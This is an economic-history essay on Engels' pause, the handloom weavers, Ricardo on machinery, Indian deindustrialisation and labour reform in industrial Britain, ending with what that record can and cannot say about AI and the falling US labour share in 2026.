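Crafts also finds that capital's share rose, but at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from about 22 percent to under 9. He calls this a redistribution from the old rich to the new rich. He places any Engels' pause in labour's share in the late eighteenth century, before steam mattered much.

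Crafts has the stronger case on labour's share. Allen's own later work, based on contemporary tables of the number and earnings of families in each class, puts it at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. The slow growth of living standards is harder to dismiss. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by only 16 percent and the purchasing power of wages by 12 percent. Wages lagged slightly behind output, but they grew slowly mainly because output per worker did too. Crafts estimates that total factor productivity grew by less than 0.4 percent a year until 1830.

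### War, food prices and population

Britain was at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815. War and bad harvests raised food prices, and then the Corn Laws kept out cheap foreign grain until 1846. Allen leaves these events out because his model reproduces the pause without them. But that fit does not prove that they had no effect, especially as workers spent so much on food.

Population growth probably mattered more. The population grew by about 0.36 percent a year from 1700 to 1770 and by 1.13 percent from 1770 to 1820. Crafts calculates that before industrialisation, growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter over those fifty years, so the small rise was a good result. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the fall in wages before 1800 to population growth. When Allen ran his model without population growth, wages kept up with output and the pause disappeared.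 But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages rose strongly, so population growth cannot be the whole explanation.

### The handloom weavers

Averages do not show who lost most. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century, but only 300 by about 1795. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful while people still wove it by hand, so merchants needed many more weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and people could do it at home. In the best years, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver might earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

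Inventors then mechanised weaving too. Power looms were hardly faster than hand looms at first, but by the mid-1820s a boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home.

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their average weekly earnings | 20s | 8s 3d |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their average weekly earnings | 10s 1d | 10s 4d |

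A parliamentary committee calculated that the weavers' weekly pay could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, taking an average of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. By 1830 the weavers earned 6s 3d.

Hand weavers' earnings were falling from 1806, but factories still had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, so the power loom cannot explain all of the fall. The number of hand weavers kept growing during this time. Much of the early fall probably came from too many people entering an easy trade, after which the power loom removed any chance of recovery. By 1833 there were about 100,000 power looms, and by 1850 only 43,000 hand weavers remained.

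Many weavers stayed in the trade for decades on very low pay. Some disliked factory discipline, but most had few alternatives. Cotton factories were growing too slowly to employ them all, and factory owners often preferred to hire women and children, who cost less. No other industry nearby was booming. The spinners' experience had been a poor guide to the weavers' prospects, because spinning machines had created work in the next stage of production and the power loom did not.

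The economist David Ricardo seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In 1817 he rejected an argument that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, and in 1819, as a new member of Parliament, he said that machinery did not reduce it. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to his *Principles of Political Economy* and admitted there that his opinion had changed considerably.

In that chapter he reasons from a numerical example. A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on wages each year. His men produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, leaving him £2,000 in profit. One year half the men build a machine worth £7,500 instead, while the other half produce £7,500 worth of necessities. The capitalist is as rich as before, but after spending his usual £2,000 on himself, he has only £5,500 left for next year's wages, so he has to dismiss more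 than half of his men.

Ricardo thought the job losses from machinery could be temporary. If the machine raised profits or lowered prices, the capitalist could save more and eventually hire again. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that the weavers' protests influenced him. The timing fits, but nobody has found a statement by Ricardo confirming this.

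### What wages leave out

Much of what people gained and lost is also not reflected in their pay. The historian E. P. Thompson stressed that weavers had controlled their own working day and that the whole family had worked and eaten together around the loom. In a factory they worked long fixed hours under an overseer. Children had always worked, but many of those whose memoirs survive began at about ten, and the mills took some who were younger.

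Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and in parts of the city 33 privies served more than 7,000 people. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in the largest provincial towns fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, when the national average was about 40. Employers in such places may have had to pay more to attract workers. If so, part of the rise in wages only compensated workers for dirt and disease and did not make them better off.

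Army records suggest that men born in the 1840s were shorter than men born in the 1820s, perhaps because they ate worse or were ill more often as children. The army relied on volunteers, which weakens this evidence. If civilian jobs improved, tall and healthy men had less reason to enlist, and the average recruit would be shorter even if the population's average height had not fallen.

Some workers felt freer. The historian Emma Griffin read about 350 working-class autobiographies and found many men who welcomed steadier work and the chance to leave a bad employer. Women rarely wrote of such gains.

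### India and the wider world

Cheap British cloth displaced workers in other countries. In 1750 India made perhaps a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and sold cotton cloth across Asia, Africa and Europe. Parliament had banned or taxed most Indian cottons in Britain since the start of the century, but British rule later opened India to British cloth at low duties. By the 1880s British mills supplied more than half of the cotton cloth that Indians bought. Hand spinners lost most of their work. Many weavers survived by using cheap machine-made yarn, and cloth buyers paid less.

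Machinery only partly explains why India fell behind Britain. Broadberry and two colleagues estimate that Indian output per head fell from over 60 percent of the British level in 1600 to less than 15 percent by 1871. Much of this decline came before Lancashire's mills opened, during wars, droughts and the break-up of the Mughal empire. David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson conclude that these troubles hurt Indian industry first, and that British competition did most of its damage after about 1810.

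In *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (2023), Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel use wages, heights and death rates from five world regions to argue that most people before the sixteenth century could meet their basic needs. They argue that wages often fell below subsistence as capitalism spread, through conquest, forced labour and the loss of common land as well as through markets. They date lasting improvement to the late nineteenth century in north-western Europe and to the twentieth century elsewhere, and credit it to labour movements, anti-colonial movements and public services. They reject the usual estimate that most of the world was extremely poor in 1820 because it relies on GDP figures, which miss much of what people grew, gathered or shared rather than bought.

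The objection about GDP is reasonable, but their wage data have a similar problem. The data are mostly day wages of unskilled men in towns, multiplied by 250 to estimate a year's income. Few people in 1500 earned such wages, and if Humphries and Weisdorf are right, English labourers then worked far fewer than 250 days a year, so the method makes the distant past look too prosperous. Critics also object that the study counts war, epidemics and empire as effects of capitalism, so it cannot show what markets or machines did on their own.

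The same two authors estimate that British rule caused about 100 million excess deaths in India between 1880 and 1920. The figure depends on what death rate they treat as normal. They get about 50 million using India's own rate in the 1880s and 165 million using the rate in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England. The period also includes the influenza pandemic of 1918. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy disputes that British rule was to blame, arguing that India's famines came mainly from its climate and from how little any government then knew or could do. The rise in mortality counts heavily against colonial government, but there is no reliable Indian death rate from before British rule to compare it with.

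### Did reform raise wages?

Acemoglu and Johnson think workers benefited after about 1850 for two reasons. New industries such as railways and engineering created jobs that machines could not do, and workers gained the power to demand a share of the gains. Before 1832, fewer than one man in ten could vote.

| Year | Change in the law |
|---|---|
| 1824 | Parliament ends the ban on trade unions, though it restricts them again the next year |
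| 1833 | Textile mills may no longer employ most children under nine |
| 1846 | Parliament repeals the Corn Laws |
| 1847 | Women and teenagers in textile mills get a ten-hour day |
| 1867 | Many working men in towns get the vote |
| 1871–75 | Unions gain legal protection, and leaving a job early stops being a crime |

The dates fit the first reason better. By Crafts's figures, the purchasing power of wages grew by 1 percent a year from 1830 to 1860, before most workers could vote. Even in 1888, unions had only about 750,000 members, or one worker in twenty. The new jobs came earlier. Between 1798 and 1846, the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations, such as clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 8.6 to 15.4 percent.

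There is better evidence that a later change in the law raised wages. Until 1875, employers could have workers prosecuted for leaving before their contract ended. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that after Parliament abolished the penalty, wages rose faster in counties that had seen more prosecutions. Reform probably did more for children, working hours and health than for pay, because Parliament could directly limit hours or fund sewers.

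By contrast, *Techno-economics (1)* says that the Chartists, who campaigned for the vote, gained ground only once wages were growing. But Parliament rejected their petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848, so better pay did not win them the vote, though it may have helped workers to organise later.

### The record in arguments about AI

According to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse*, prominent people in Silicon Valley often invoke Engels' pause. In May 2026, *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, from MIT's Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, used the weavers to argue that workers gain from AI only if it creates new tasks for them and they have enough bargaining power. It also describes an economy that boomed while workers received none of the benefits. The weavers' collapse is well documented, but output per worker rose only 16 percent over fifty years,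 which is too slow to call a boom.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues instead in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* that labour's share of income changed little and that war debts, bad harvests and slow productivity growth held wages down. These are fair points. ITIF also says readers should distrust the phrase "Engels' pause" because it came from Engels, but Allen coined it in 2009.

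The optimists' best evidence suggests that wages rose slowly because productivity did. If so, the industrial revolution cannot show what happens to workers when machines improve quickly. Crafts likewise advises economists who want an example of rapid labour-saving progress to look elsewhere. The economists who signed *We Must Act Now* expect faster change than Britain had, so Britain's experience wouldn't be much of a guide, whether or not the pause occurred.

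In Allen's model, the pause in wage growth ended because capitalists invested their profits in mills and machines that needed people to run them. If firms could instead invest in AI that did the work itself, more capital would not necessarily raise wages.

Sarah O'Connor, who wrote the Financial Times column, thinks both sides are relying on the wrong evidence. She argues that the wage data are too patchy and that Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal unions or modern welfare state. She also doubts that averages capture what mattered most, such as health, security and independence. She is right that nobody should base a forecast about AI on whether real wages rose by 12 or 46 percent. But her warning applies less to the weavers, because the wage lists, piece rates and parliamentary evidence are consistent with one another.

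### The American labour share in 2026

Labour's share of output in American nonfarm businesses was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The share averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s, 61.7 percent in the 1990s and 55.5 percent since the start of 2020, according to S&P Global (2026). On a different measure, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of all domestic income. That could make 2026 the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

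Most of the decline in the labour share came before AI could have caused it. Haver Analytics, whose measure excludes some business taxes, finds that the share fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022, and saw no further fall due to AI by early 2026. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that the drop since the pandemic resembles earlier ones. But econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, considers it unusual for the share to fall while unemployment is low, and thinks the decline is real even after correcting for measurement errors.

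Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4 percent and real hourly pay by 0.7 percent. *Techno-economics (1)* describes fast productivity growth with weak wage growth as the first sign that AI is hurting workers. One year of data is too little to tell whether that is happening. As in Britain, part of such a gap can arise because consumer prices rise faster than the prices of what businesses produce.

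Labour's share of income in America has fallen by about 10 percentage points since the 1980s. Allen's and Crafts's estimates of labour's share in Britain in 1860 differ by 16 points. A fall as large as America's could therefore have happened during the industrial revolution without historians being able to agree that it did.
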